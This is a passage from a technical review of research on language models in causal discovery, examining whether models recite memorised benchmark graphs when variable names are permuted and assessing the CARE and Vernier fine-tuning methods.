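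| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.137 | 0.220 |
| o4-mini | 0.152 | 0.242 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.300 | 0.404 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.367 | 0.437 |
| Algorithms alone | 0.361 | 0.385 |

GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini are close to the baseline on both networks. A reciting model's score on a single arrangement typically differs from its average by about 0.12 on Asia and 0.23 on Earthquake, so even an average over 100 tables would often be off by 0.01 or 0.02. The paper doesn't report how many tables each score is averaged over. o4-mini's 0.242 on Earthquake could come from chance or from slight use of the algorithms' graphs.

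A score at the baseline doesn't prove recitation, though, because eight arrows drawn at random would also average 0.143 on Asia. Two other results support recitation. With the original names, o4-mini reproduced the familiar graph perfectly, so it was able to recite it. With permuted names, it scored 0.152, although copying the graphs in the prompt would have scored about 0.36. It could use those graphs, since they raised its score with random names from at most 0.078 to between 0.219 and 0.293, but it apparently ignored them when the names suggested something else. Counting how many of its predicted arrows belong to the familiar graph would test this more directly, but the paper doesn't report that count.

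The permuted scores without any rows are a control. A model given only eight medical terms can't detect that they were shuffled, so the familiar graph is its best answer. o4-mini scored 0.160 in that condition and 0.153 with 200 rows, so the rows made no visible difference.

Blind guessing also complicates the scores for random names. A model that draws $m$ arrows at random on Asia's eight columns gets one in seven right on average, so

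$$\mathbb{E}[F_1] = \frac{2m/7}{m+8}$$

With 28 random arrows, one for each pair of columns, the expected F1 is 0.22. GPT-4.1-mini's 0.209 is therefore no evidence that it learned anything from the 200 rows, although its score did start at zero. o4-mini's 0.052 doesn't show that it was worse than the others at reading data, either. That score is far below what eight random arrows would get, probably because o4-mini often gave very few arrows or none. Giving no arrows is the right response when there are neither rows nor meaningful names, but it gets an F1 of zero.

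### How much the rows could reveal

Low scores with random names would be stronger evidence against the models if a good statistician could do much better with the same 200 rows, but two things limit how well anyone could do.

One is that observations can't determine the direction of three of Asia's eight arrows, however many rows there are. The network has two v-structures, tub → either ← lung and either → dysp ← bronc, which fix four arrows. The arrow either → xray is fixed too, because reversing it would create new v-structures. That leaves three:

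- asia → tub, which can point either way
- smoke → lung and smoke → bronc, which can point any way except both into smoke

Two options for the first and three for the other pair give six graphs that fit the data equally well. This matches the number for Asia in a study of several benchmark networks by Mohsin, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?*

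A solver that has unlimited data, ignores variable names and picks one of the six graphs at random will get six to eight arrows right, for an average F1 of 0.85. If it instead leaves out the three arrows it can't determine, its F1 is 0.77. So o4-mini's perfect score was higher than data alone could be expected to produce.

*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* merged the results of three algorithms run on samples of 10,000 rows. The merged graph connected exactly the right pairs of variables and belonged to the right group of six graphs, but two of its arrows pointed backwards. Its F1 was therefore 0.750, the lowest score any graph in that group can get.

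Guessing raises F1 here, so F1 can also overstate the value of a language model's advice. When Mohsin and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.5 choose directions for connections that an algorithm had left undirected, the average F1 over five networks rose by 0.186. Choosing by coin flip raised it by 0.104. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore came from choosing any direction at all, although the remaining 0.083 suggests that the model's choices were better than guesses.

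The other limit is the size of the table. In the usual version of the Asia network, about one patient in 100 has visited Asia and about one in 100 has tuberculosis. A table of 200 patients contains about two of each, so no method could reliably detect the effect of one on the other. This is probably one reason the algorithms scored only 0.36 to 0.41. They may also have been a poor fit, since two of the seven assume linear relations and all of Asia's variables are yes-or-no.

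The algorithms scored 0.362 with original names, 0.413 with random ones and 0.361 with permuted ones. The algorithms ignore names, so differences of 0.05 in this experiment can evidently arise for other reasons, such as sampling variation.

But 200 rows are enough for the simpler task of noticing that the familiar graph doesn't fit the permuted headings. The X-ray is abnormal for 98% of patients with tuberculosis or lung cancer and 5% of the rest. A typical table of 200 rows is about 30 trillion times as probable if those two columns are related in this way as if they were independent. With 50 rows, the ratio is still more than 2,000. In about seven out of ten arrangements of the names, the familiar graph has no arrow between the names given to these two columns, and an indirect connection could seldom explain such a strong relation.

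The earlier defence of trusting the headings was that they are usually right and a short table can't outweigh them. It therefore excuses a model for failing to find all the correct arrows, but not for repeating the graph the headings suggest after 200 rows. Dong and colleagues' result is best read as a failure to detect a conflict between the headings and the data. Detecting that conflict is easier than causal discovery.

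### Giving the model an algorithm's answer

Dong and colleagues included the algorithms' graphs because language models read a list of arrows more easily than a table of numbers. They call these graphs "sufficient statistics", a term for summaries that keep all the relevant information in the data. The term overstates the quality of these graphs, which have an F1 of about 0.36.

With original names and 50 rows, adding the graphs lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score from 0.988 to 0.858 and GPT-4o-mini's from 0.693 to 0.497. It hardly affected o4-mini and raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 0.404 to 0.496. A model that already gets most of the answer right ought to do worse if it gives some weight to a mostly wrong suggestion, though the researchers found the drops surprising.

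The weaker models look better once the names are permuted. GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.353 and 0.374 on Asia regardless of the number of rows, and the algorithms scored 0.361, so it was most likely copying them. With 50 rows, renaming lowered GPT-4o-mini's F1 by 0.13 and o4-mini's by 0.84. Judged by that gap alone, GPT-4o-mini depends much less on names. But deferring to whatever graph is in the prompt isn't causal reasoning either. A model that combined the two sources well would follow the names only when they fit the evidence, and none of the four models did this. Dong and colleagues designed CARE's training to teach it.

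Another approach is to decide in advance which questions a model may answer using the variables' names. Lyu, Turcan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving constraint-based discovery with robust propagation and LLM priors*, first use statistical tests to find which variables are connected. They then ask a language model only about the directions of those connections, giving it the names, descriptions and test results. They repeat each question, swap the order of the two possible answers, and keep a direction only if most answers favour it in both orders. Finally, they discard any direction that would create a cycle or contradict the independences found in the data.

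On a permuted Asia table, this last check could catch a misleading name that led the model to reverse an arrow in a v-structure. But the data fit either direction between the columns for visiting Asia and tuberculosis, so the check would miss an error there, and the names would determine the direction, correctly or not.

### Medical knowledge or memory of the benchmark

o4-mini's perfect score without data has two possible sources. The model may know enough medicine to work out the graph, or it may remember the Asia network itself, which has appeared in textbooks and software manuals since 1988. Permuting the names doesn't distinguish between these, because it makes both kinds of knowledge misleading.

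The arrows absent from the graph are a clue. Someone with some medical knowledge would connect smoking to lung cancer, but would have less obvious reason to stop at exactly eight arrows, or to make tuberculosis and lung cancer affect breathing only through a variable that means "tuberculosis or lung cancer". They would probably find most of the true arrows and add a few plausible extras.

*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* disguised the Asia network by changing "asia" to "endemic_travel", renaming the other variables in the same way, and calling the subject "respiratory_diagnosis". It then merged 18 replies from three inexpensive models, including GPT-4.1-mini. The merged graph had an F1 of 0.842 and three errors, so it must have included all eight true arrows and three false ones.

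In Dong and colleagues' test with the original names, GPT-4.1-mini alone scored about 0.98. Together, these results suggest that general medical knowledge is enough to find the true arrows, and that memory of the benchmark helps a model leave out false ones. This conclusion is tentative, because merging replies from several models can itself add arrows.

When the researchers combined the disguised-name graph with the one from 10,000 rows, they recovered the Asia network exactly. The data let them remove the three extra arrows, and the names let them correct the two backwards ones. The two methods showed the same strengths across the 26 networks in the study. The algorithms detected 80% of the true arrows on average and the language models 60%, but the models got the direction right for 96% of the arrows they detected, compared with 77% for the algorithms.

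Only 7% of the language models' false arrows were true arrows reversed. Another 31% joined a cause to an indirect effect, and 30% joined two variables with a common cause. Knowing what the names mean seems to help the models much more in telling which of two things comes first than in telling whether one affects the other directly.

### Recognising a network without recalling it

The disguises may not have hidden the network's identity. In the audit described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 rated how recognisable each network was, from 0 to 10. Asia scored 10 with its original names and 7 or 8 with the disguised ones. Alarm, a network for monitoring hospital patients, scored 9 even in disguise. Claude identified it partly because it had 37 variables, including recognisable groups of heart and breathing measurements.

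These scores are unreliable. With a short prompt, Claude rated a crop-growing network called Barley as harder to identify under its real names (4) than under the disguised ones (8). Another Claude model wrote the disguised names after seeing each network's full definition, including its arrows, so its wording could have hinted at the graph.

A model can also recognise a network without remembering the direction of every arrow. Mohsin and colleagues asked the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, only about the connections whose direction can't be determined from data. They ran 80 rounds on each of three networks, Asia, Child (heart disease in newborns) and Sachs (signalling between proteins), and took the majority answer from 15 replies to each question. The majority answers for Asia were all correct in every round, while Child and Sachs each had at least one wrong answer in every round.

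In the audit, Claude had rated Child at 8 or 9 and Sachs at 9, higher than the disguised Asia. If recognition were enough to retrieve a graph, Claude should have got all three right. The prompts named two variables at a time and didn't mention the benchmark, which may have made recall harder. Still, the simplest explanation is that Asia's undetermined arrows are common knowledge (smoking causes lung cancer) and those in Child and Sachs aren't.

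Mohsin and colleagues also varied what the prompt revealed. They gave Claude pairs of connected variables, without any rows of data, and asked which one caused the other. Claude could also answer that it couldn't tell. The main test used five networks, including Asia and Alarm, and a smaller test used three others, including Barley. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the percentage correct among definite answers in brackets.

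| Prompt | Five main networks | Three other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Original names and descriptions | 89 (93) | 80 (86) |
| Benchmark not identified | 87 (90) | not tested |
| Variables made anonymous | 82 (87) | 64 (73) |
| Descriptions shuffled | 55 (73) | 37 (55) |

Hiding the benchmark's identity lowered Claude's score by only two points, so Claude didn't need the prompt to identify the network. It may have recognized the network from the variables. The scores for anonymous variables are too high for prompts without any meaning, so some meaning must have remained, probably in the descriptions. That condition is therefore not comparable to Dong and colleagues' random strings.

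With shuffled descriptions, 73% of Claude's definite answers were correct in the five main networks. If Claude had only the mismatched descriptions to go on, it should have been right about half the time, as it nearly was in the other three networks, so something else was helping it. That could be memory of well-known benchmarks, but Mohsin and colleagues say that cues from the order of the variables are also possible. The two tests also used different sampling settings. The main test made 1,280 requests per condition, about ten for each pair, so it covered only about 128 pairs, and a gap of a few points could easily depend on a handful of them.

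These prompts contained no rows of data, so they can't show whether Claude would have changed its answer when the data contradicted a name. In a separate analysis, the researchers used the answers to finish graphs that an algorithm had estimated from data. Correct descriptions raised F1 by 0.04 to 0.10 over shuffled ones. This effect is much smaller because the algorithm had already set which variables were connected, and the language model could influence only a limited number of directions.

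When Zhou and colleagues gave benchmark variables clearer names, the models' scores rose. This older result is some evidence against word-for-word recall, because changing memorised labels should have lowered the scores. However, the researchers took some of the new wording from websites about the same benchmarks, so the models could have been trained on it.

They also gave GPT models up to 1,500 rows of data, which improved results on small and medium-sized networks. Every table used the real variable names, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement came from analysing the numbers. Even with names, background information and data, GPT-4-Turbo's graph for Asia needed eight corrections, as many as a graph with no edges would need, while its graph for Earthquake needed one.

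Distinguishing domain knowledge from memory of a benchmark requires networks that no model has seen. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* recommends inventing new networks, or removing some variables from old ones so that a model can't identify a network by the number and grouping of its variables. If the removed variables have both causes and effects, a memorised graph will also be partly wrong.

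## Training on permuted names and omitted variables: the CARE experiment

Dong and colleagues built training data by omitting variables and permuting names, hoping to teach a small model when to trust the names and when to trust the evidence. They posted their method, CARE, as a preprint in November 2025. The appendix still contains a drafting note about specifying the versions of the untrained models they used.

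### How the training works

The training data come from four networks with known graphs and probabilities: Asia, Earthquake, Survey and Alarm. Survey has six variables and six arrows. Age and sex affect education, which affects occupation and place of residence, which in turn affect how a person travels. Alarm, which has 37 variables and 46 arrows, is the hospital-monitoring network, not the burglar alarm in Earthquake. Dong and colleagues build each training example in four steps.

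1. Draw a table of records from one network's probabilities.
2. Put the columns in random order. Then leave the names alone, shuffle them among the columns, or remove some variables, and update the correct graph to match.
3. Write a prompt with background information and the question. It can also include rows from the table and the graphs that standard algorithms found in the data.
4. Use the correct graph, written as a list of arrows, as the reply that the model should learn to give.

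In CARE, the model receives instructions to combine its causal knowledge about the world with the algorithms' output, along with a warning that this output may be wrong. The instructions don't mention that the names may be shuffled, so the model has to learn this from the examples.

With thousands of altered tables from each network, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B for 30 epochs, or passes through the training set. To save memory they used low-rank adapters, which leave the model's original weights frozen and train a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$, the adapted matrix is

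$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns and $A$ only $r$ rows. Dong and colleagues set $r$ to 8 and $\alpha$ to 16. For a matrix with 1,536 rows and columns, training then adjusts 24,576 numbers instead of about 2.4 million.

For the test, Dong and colleagues drew new tables from the same four networks. GPT-4.1-mini, acting as judge, listed the arrows in each reply and counted how many were correct, missing or extra. A short program could compare the lists of arrows, and they don't report how often the judge made mistakes. The scoring may also favour CARE slightly. If a reply has a section labelled as the answer, the judge ignores everything else, and CARE was trained to use that label. If an untrained model doesn't use the label, the judge may treat a possible arrow the model mentions as a prediction.

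### The scores

The table gives F1 scores. The untrained models also received the algorithms' graphs. Their scores on Asia with original names match the earlier results for 50 rows, so the data tables here probably had 50 rows too.

| Network | Condition | Algorithms | Untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini | o4-mini | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | Original | 0.362 | 0.496 | 0.497 | 0.858 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
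| Asia | Omitted | 0.371 | 0.336 | 0.380 | 0.824 | 0.978 | 0.991 |
| Asia | Permuted | 0.361 | 0.300 | 0.367 | 0.137 | 0.152 | 0.460 |
| Survey | Original | 0.282 | 0.306 | 0.313 | 0.268 | 0.319 | 0.979 |
| Survey | Omitted | 0.299 | 0.293 | 0.308 | 0.269 | 0.301 | 0.997 |
| Survey | Permuted | 0.271 | 0.268 | 0.293 | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.792 |
| Earthquake | Original | 0.419 | 0.397 | 0.447 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
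| Earthquake | Omitted | 0.481 | 0.475 | 0.549 | 0.979 | 0.971 | 1.000 |
| Earthquake | Permuted | 0.385 | 0.404 | 0.437 | 0.220 | 0.242 | 0.623 |
| Alarm | Original | 0.301 | 0.400 | 0.420 | 0.425 | 0.487 | 0.990 |
| Alarm | Omitted | 0.314 | 0.362 | 0.458 | 0.395 | 0.507 | 0.971 |
| Alarm | Permuted | 0.326 | 0.409 | 0.529 | 0.446 | 0.415 | 0.618 |

CARE had the best score everywhere except on Earthquake with original names, where two untrained models got perfect scores. On permuted tables, it beat the best alternative by about 0.09 on Asia and Alarm, 0.19 on Earthquake and 0.50 on Survey.

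The algorithms' scores are a weak standard of comparison. Dong and colleagues don't say whether they averaged over the seven algorithms. On permuted Alarm, where the names are misleading, the untrained GPT-4o-mini scored 0.529 after receiving graphs that scored 0.326. Combining those graphs sensibly must therefore raise the score considerably even without training, and CARE's 0.618 is less impressive compared with 0.529.

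### Signs that the model memorised the graphs

The score of 0.979 on Survey with original names is hard to explain as causal discovery. The column headings are single letters, such as R for residence, and evidently didn't help the untrained models much. The records can't help much either. In the usual version of the network, 75% of people with a high-school education live in a big city, compared with 80% of people with a university degree. A table of 50 people includes about 13 with a degree. Such a table is typically only about 1.07 times as probable if education and residence are related this way as if they are independent, so no method could reliably find the arrow between them. The algorithms' graphs scored only 0.282. The simplest explanation is that the model learned Survey's six arrows during training, when the same headings repeatedly came with the same answer.

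The results on Alarm suggest the same conclusion. In *CauScientist*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, for Alarm's graph without giving it any records, and it scored 0.339. In the same paper, FCI, one of the seven algorithms in CARE's prompts, scored 0.516 on 5,000 records, some of them from interventions. The paper's best combination of a language model and statistics scored 0.763. CARE scored 0.990, apparently from 50 rows.

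It also scored almost the same on Alarm's 37 variables as on Asia's eight. By contrast, *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models do worse on recent benchmarks as causal graphs become more complex. The similar scores on Alarm and Asia may mean that the model remembered the graphs, since inferring them should be much harder with 37 variables than with eight.

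Testing on new tables rules out memorising particular records, but the model could still have memorised the graphs, which are the correct answers. Dong and colleagues argue that new tables rule out memorisation, though they acknowledge that the model may have seen the test graphs in training. They also suggest that low-rank adapters can reduce overfitting, but the four graphs have only 64 arrows in total, which is very little for even a small adapter to store.

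A related problem appeared with Corr2Cause, whose variables are just letters. According to *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025), models fine-tuned on it score well on similar questions but fail when someone relabels the variables.

### What the permuted scores show

By one measure, CARE's training made the model more dependent on names. The table gives F1 with original names minus F1 with permuted names.

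| Network | Untrained Qwen2.5-1.5B | CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | 0.196 | 0.540 |
| Survey | 0.038 | 0.187 |
| Earthquake | −0.007 | 0.330 |
| Alarm | −0.009 | 0.372 |

The difference grew on every network because scores with original names rose more than scores with permuted ones. But the permuted scores did rise, and reciting the familiar graphs can't account for them. Suppose CARE recites the familiar graph for some permuted tables and is perfect on the rest. If $b$ is the recitation baseline and $F$ is CARE's average score, the share of tables on which it doesn't recite is

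$$\frac{F-b}{1-b}$$

This gives 37% for Asia, 53% for Earthquake, 60% for Alarm and 74% for Survey, assuming fully random shuffles. If CARE wasn't perfect on the remaining tables, the shares must be higher. The training therefore taught the model to use something in the prompt besides the names.

CARE may have relied on something other than evidence about causes. With the textbook's probabilities, the alarm in Earthquake never sounds in about 88% of 50-row tables, so its column is all zeros and shows no relation to any other. If burglaries and earthquakes were ten times as common, this would still happen in 44% of tables. Since all four arrows in the graph touch the alarm, nobody could infer the graph from relations between the columns of such a table. Unless the algorithms saw many more rows than the model did, CARE probably needed some other information to identify the graph.

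It may have learned to recognise the columns from their values. John phones on about 5% of days and burglaries are far rarer, so a column headed Burglary with three 1s in 50 rows is probably John's. Survey's columns may be even easier to recognise, because age and transport have three categories each and the other variables have two. Dong and colleagues don't describe how they print the values, but if the tables print the categories in words, a column headed S with entries such as "car" and "train" is plainly not about sex. This explanation would fit CARE's permuted scores, which are highest on Survey and lowest on Asia, where all eight columns are yes-or-no.

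If the model recognises the columns, it can put the shuffled names into a graph it has memorised. Even partial recognition helps a lot. There are 29,281 possible causal graphs over five named variables, but only 30 have the shape of the Earthquake graph, so a model that has learned this shape only has to choose among those 30. Permuting the names changes which variable goes where but not the shape, so it can't show whether the model would find a shape it hadn't seen.

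Even an ideal solver would show part of the remaining gap between original and permuted scores. Suppose half of the complete Earthquake tables in training have their true names and the other half have them randomly rearranged. Before a solver looks at the records, the familiar graph is then 31 times as probable as any other. When a table contains little evidence, the best guess is still the familiar graph, which is right for a table with true names and scores 0.20 on average for a permuted one.

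The same calculation shows a weakness in Dong and colleagues' account of the training as Bayesian updating of the model's background knowledge. How much the trained model relies on names depends partly on how many permuted tables it was trained on. That number, which the preprint doesn't report, reflects a choice about the training set rather than how often names are misleading in the world.

### Omitted variables as training data

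A model needs the records much less when variables are omitted than when names are permuted. Permuted tables have the same headings as ordinary ones but different answers, so a model can't get both right from the headings alone. When variables are omitted, the remaining headings determine the answer, so a model can store one graph for each set of headings and ignore the records. Dong and colleagues don't report how many variables they remove, but removing one or two leaves only 15 possible sets of headings for Earthquake and 36 for Asia. With thousands of training tables, each set could appear many times.

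The untrained models' scores show that the omission test depends little on data. On Asia, o4-mini scored 0.978 with variables omitted but 0.152 with names permuted. On Earthquake, a model that recited the familiar arrows would score 0.80 on average if one randomly chosen variable were missing. Both o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored higher. They may have guessed the new arrows from common sense, or the test may seldom have removed the alarm.

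A harder exercise would omit a variable and also permute the remaining names. Each combination of changes that Dong and colleagues describe pairs column reordering with either permutation or omission, but not both.

It is also unclear whether the correct graphs used for training record hidden common causes. When smoking is omitted from the Asia network, FCI can report a two-headed arrow between lung cancer and bronchitis. If the target graph leaves them unconnected, training teaches the model to disregard a correct finding.

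Two newer systems, neither of them a language model, handle this explicitly. Both learn from the values in artificial tables without seeing any names. *CDFM* (Qiao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) marks a hidden common cause with a two-headed arrow between the two variables it affects. If there is already a direct arrow between them, it keeps only that one. In the earlier farming example, where unmeasured soil quality affects both irrigation and erosion, the target would contain only irrigation → erosion.

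Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *FoundCause*, list the direct arrows in one table of targets and the pairs that share a hidden cause in another, so irrigation and erosion appear in both. When they hide variables in training, they favour those with at least two effects, because hiding these is likely to leave a hidden common cause.

Finding hidden causes proved difficult even with this training. When Blöbaum and colleagues hid a random 15% of the variables in 14 benchmark datasets, FoundCause's F1 for identifying pairs with a hidden common cause was 0.087, compared with 0.064 for FCI and 0.052 for CDFM. Removing the part of FoundCause that predicts hidden causes raised its average F1 for ordinary arrows from 0.531 to 0.571, though the researchers trained each version only once. Both versions trained on tables with hidden variables, so this result doesn't show that omission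 is bad training data.

Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed*, studied a different skill, calculating probabilities from a causal graph. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, using either supervised fine-tuning, as in CARE, or reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program verifies as correct. Reinforcement learning improved marginalisation over variables only in models that were already reasonably competent. It generalised better than supervised fine-tuning only for some model sizes and question types. CARE's model is smaller than any of these, so it may be unlikely to learn marginalisation as a general procedure, although CARE's task, inferring a graph, is different.

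Dong and colleagues trained only one version of CARE, with all the changes together, so they can't tell what omission contributed. They would need at least one version trained on unaltered tables, one with permutation added, one with omission added and one with both. The first matters most, because if it also scored close to 1 on the original Survey and Alarm, the altered copies would not be responsible for CARE's most striking results.

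### Testing on graphs outside the training set

A better test would train on three of the networks and hold out the fourth, keeping its graph out of CARE's training data in any form. Survey would be the most informative network to hold out, since the model apparently hadn't learned it before fine-tuning. If CARE's score on Survey fell from 0.979 to about 0.3, most of the original result would have come from learning the graph. The other networks, especially Asia and Earthquake, would be less informative because they may have appeared in the model's pretraining data. Newly invented networks with meaningful variable names and enough rows to reveal their structure would be better still, and results on them could distinguish several explanations.

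| Score on a new graph | What CARE has probably learned |
|---|---|
| Well above the algorithms with true names, and no worse than them with permuted names | To weigh names against evidence |
| About equal to a simple vote among the algorithms under both sets of names | To combine the algorithms' graphs |
| High with true names but close to the recitation baseline with permuted names | To rely on names whenever it doesn't know the network |

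FoundCause's results give a rough idea of how hard such a test is. Blöbaum and colleagues generated new artificial networks throughout training and excluded all 14 benchmarks, including Asia. FoundCause's average F1 was 0.531, slightly better than the 0.516 of GRaSP, the best traditional algorithm in their comparison and one of the seven in CARE's prompts. The datasets differ too much from Dong and colleagues' for a direct comparison with CARE, but scores close to 1 would be surprising on graphs a model hadn't seen.

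*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* is more pessimistic and presents a proof that supervised fine-tuning cannot separate graphs that generate similar data. If the data are identical, no method could separate the graphs from the data alone. The claim counts more against fine-tuning when the data differ slightly, because a statistical method could then succeed with enough rows. CARE might partly avoid this limit because it also receives variable names and the algorithms' graphs, but only a test on new graphs would show whether it uses this extra information well.

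Peng and colleagues take a different approach that requires no fine-tuning. A language model proposes adding, deleting or reversing one arrow at a time, and a program accepts the change only if it lowers the Bayesian information criterion:

$$\text{BIC} = -2L + k\ln N$$

Here $L$ is the log-likelihood of the data under the graph, $k$ is the number of probabilities the graph requires, and $N$ is the number of records. An arrow that the names suggest therefore has to improve the fit by more than the penalty for the extra probabilities. On Asia, this raised the F1 of AVICI, a data-only model, from 0.728 to 0.973. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the language model would contribute less if the variable names were hidden.

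The same check might catch many of the errors that shuffled names cause, but it can't distinguish between Markov equivalent graphs from observational data alone. Peng and colleagues also had intervention data, which CARE's tables lack.

Running CARE with held-out graphs would take little compute. Dong and colleagues report about 40 hours of training in total, typically on a single graphics card, so leaving out each of the four networks in turn should take about a week.

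## Training on paired original and renamed questions

Yu compared several versions of training on written questions, but Dong and colleagues made no such comparison for CARE. Yu's method, Vernier, trains a model on 1,500 CLadder questions, each in its original form and again with placeholders for the variable names. Both copies have the same gold answer. As in CARE, the training adjusts only a low-rank adapter.

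### The training objective

Let $p_0$ be the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no" as the first token of its reply to the original question, $p_1$ the same for the renamed question, and $y^\star$ the gold answer. For each pair, training reduces

$$-\log p_0(y^\star) - \log p_1(y^\star) + \frac{\beta}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_1) + \mathrm{KL}(p_1 \,\|\, p_0)\right]$$

The first two terms are answer supervision, and they shrink as the model becomes more confident in the gold answer. The rest is a penalty for answering the two versions differently. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

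$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_a p(a) \log \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

The weight $\beta$ is normally 1. Suppose the gold answer is yes, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% on the original and 60% on the renamed version. The supervision terms add up to 0.62 and the penalty is 0.27. If the model gave "yes" 90% on both, the supervision terms would add up to 0.21 and the penalty would be 0. The penalty would be useless alone, because a model that always gives "yes" a probability of 50% also has a penalty of 0. The supervision terms discourage this, because they would add up to 1.39 for that model.

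The penalty covers only the answer tokens because the two prompts should lead to the same answer, but not necessarily the same text. A model might reasonably begin its reply with "Smoking" after a question about smoking and with "X1" after the renamed version. Applying the penalty to the whole vocabulary would discourage this harmless difference. The test also uses only the answer tokens.

### What each part contributed

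The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B on 200 CLadder questions outside the training set.

| Training | Original names | Placeholders | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 54.5 | 8.0 |
| Originals only | 85.0 | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Originals with dropout consistency | 96.5 | 78.0 | 18.5 |
| Both forms, no penalty | 88.5 | 87.5 | 1.0 |
| Both forms, penalty on the whole vocabulary | 93.0 | 92.5 | 0.5 |
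| Both forms, penalty on answer tokens | 87.0 | 89.0 | −2.0 |

Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. The dropout-consistency method runs each original question through the network twice, with different parts off, and penalises disagreement between the two answers. The model never trains on placeholders under this method, and the gap between original and renamed questions more than doubles. Training on both forms without any penalty nearly closes the gap, so the penalty adds little on CLadder.

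Most of what the model learned from training on originals alone also worked without the names. Its accuracy with placeholders rose by 21 points, and the gap between its accuracy with names and with placeholders grew by only 1.5 points, which is three questions in a single training run. Removing the names eliminated 64% of the untrained model's advantage over chance, but only 27% of the trained model's. These results are weak support for Yu's conclusion that training on originals alone reinforces the model's reliance on names.

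The starting gap is also much smaller in larger samples. On 1,000 questions, the full method changed the gap from 2.4 points to −1.3 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.8 to −1.3 for Qwen2.5-14B. Both reductions are probably real, since their 95% intervals exclude zero. But accuracy rose far more, by about 30 points on both versions of the questions, so the training mainly taught the models to answer CLadder questions.

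### Earlier work on altered training data

Altered copies were used to break shortcuts before these models existed. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit film reviews so that positive ones became negative and vice versa, without needless changes. A simple word-based classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on other originals but 51.0% on edited ones. After training on both kinds, it scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edited reviews. The first classifier had relied partly on the word "horror", which is more common in negative reviews. Editors had no reason to remove the word, so in the combined data it appeared with both labels and stopped predicting either.

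Vernier does the opposite, changing the suspect cue and keeping the answer. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, describe a closer relative. Patients with certain conditions tend to see certain doctors, so a classifier can learn to predict the diagnosis from a doctor's writing style. Their remedy is to have a language model rewrite each note in every doctor's style and to train on the average error over all the versions:

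$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell\big(h(x_i(c)),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i(c)$ is note $i$ in the style of doctor $c$, $y_i$ is the diagnosis, $h$ is the classifier and $\ell$ measures its error. If the rewriting is accurate, each diagnosis appears equally often in every style, so style does not help predict the diagnosis.

Vernier's supervision terms look like this sum with two versions per question, but the placeholder copies don't have the same effect. Suppose 80% of the training questions about smoking have the answer yes. Adding copies that don't mention smoking leaves that figure at 80%. The copies encourage the model to learn a method that works without names, but they don't discourage it from using names when they are present. CARE's permuted names do discourage this, because the same names then come with different answers. So even with a gap of zero, a familiar name that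 points to the wrong answer might still mislead a model trained on placeholder copies.

Training on altered data has had mixed results in other tasks. In natural language inference, a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) found in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* that training on edited examples worked no better for this task than training on the same amount of ordinary data, and sometimes made models less robust.

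*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. If editors always reverse the answer by changing the verb, for example from "eating" to "drinking", a model learns to rely on verbs and may miss a change from "two children" to "three children". In one experiment, a model trained on edits that only insert words scored 79.3% on new edits of that kind. It scored 55.0% on edits that add or remove a negation, while a model trained on unedited data scored 69.3%.

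Their remedy is to make the edits more varied. Language models can now write such edits cheaply. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) uses model-written edits to target the phrases most closely tied to one label, and *CoBA* (2025) extends the approach to several biases at once.

The only change Vernier makes is to replace names with X1, X2 and so on, and Qwen2.5-14B seems to have learned it too narrowly. After training, its gap was −1.5 points with the placeholders used in training but 14.5 with "VAR_A" and "VAR_B". It still answered 77.5% of the VAR_A questions correctly, up from 53.0% before training, so much of what it learned transferred to the new placeholders. Qwen2.5-7B had no gap with "VAR_A" and "VAR_B".

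### Transfer to other benchmarks

A stricter test checks whether training on CLadder helps with CRASS and e-CARE, the multiple-choice sets in which Yu and Zhou's procedure replaces every noun. The table shows percentage accuracy on all 274 CRASS questions.

| Model | Training on CLadder | Original | Placeholders | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 83.9 | 49.6 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Both forms, no penalty | 89.1 | 70.8 | 18.2 |
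| Qwen2.5-7B | Both forms, with penalty | 87.2 | 63.9 | 23.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 89.4 | 61.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Both forms, no penalty | 92.0 | 74.5 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Both forms, with penalty | 92.3 | 75.9 | 16.4 |

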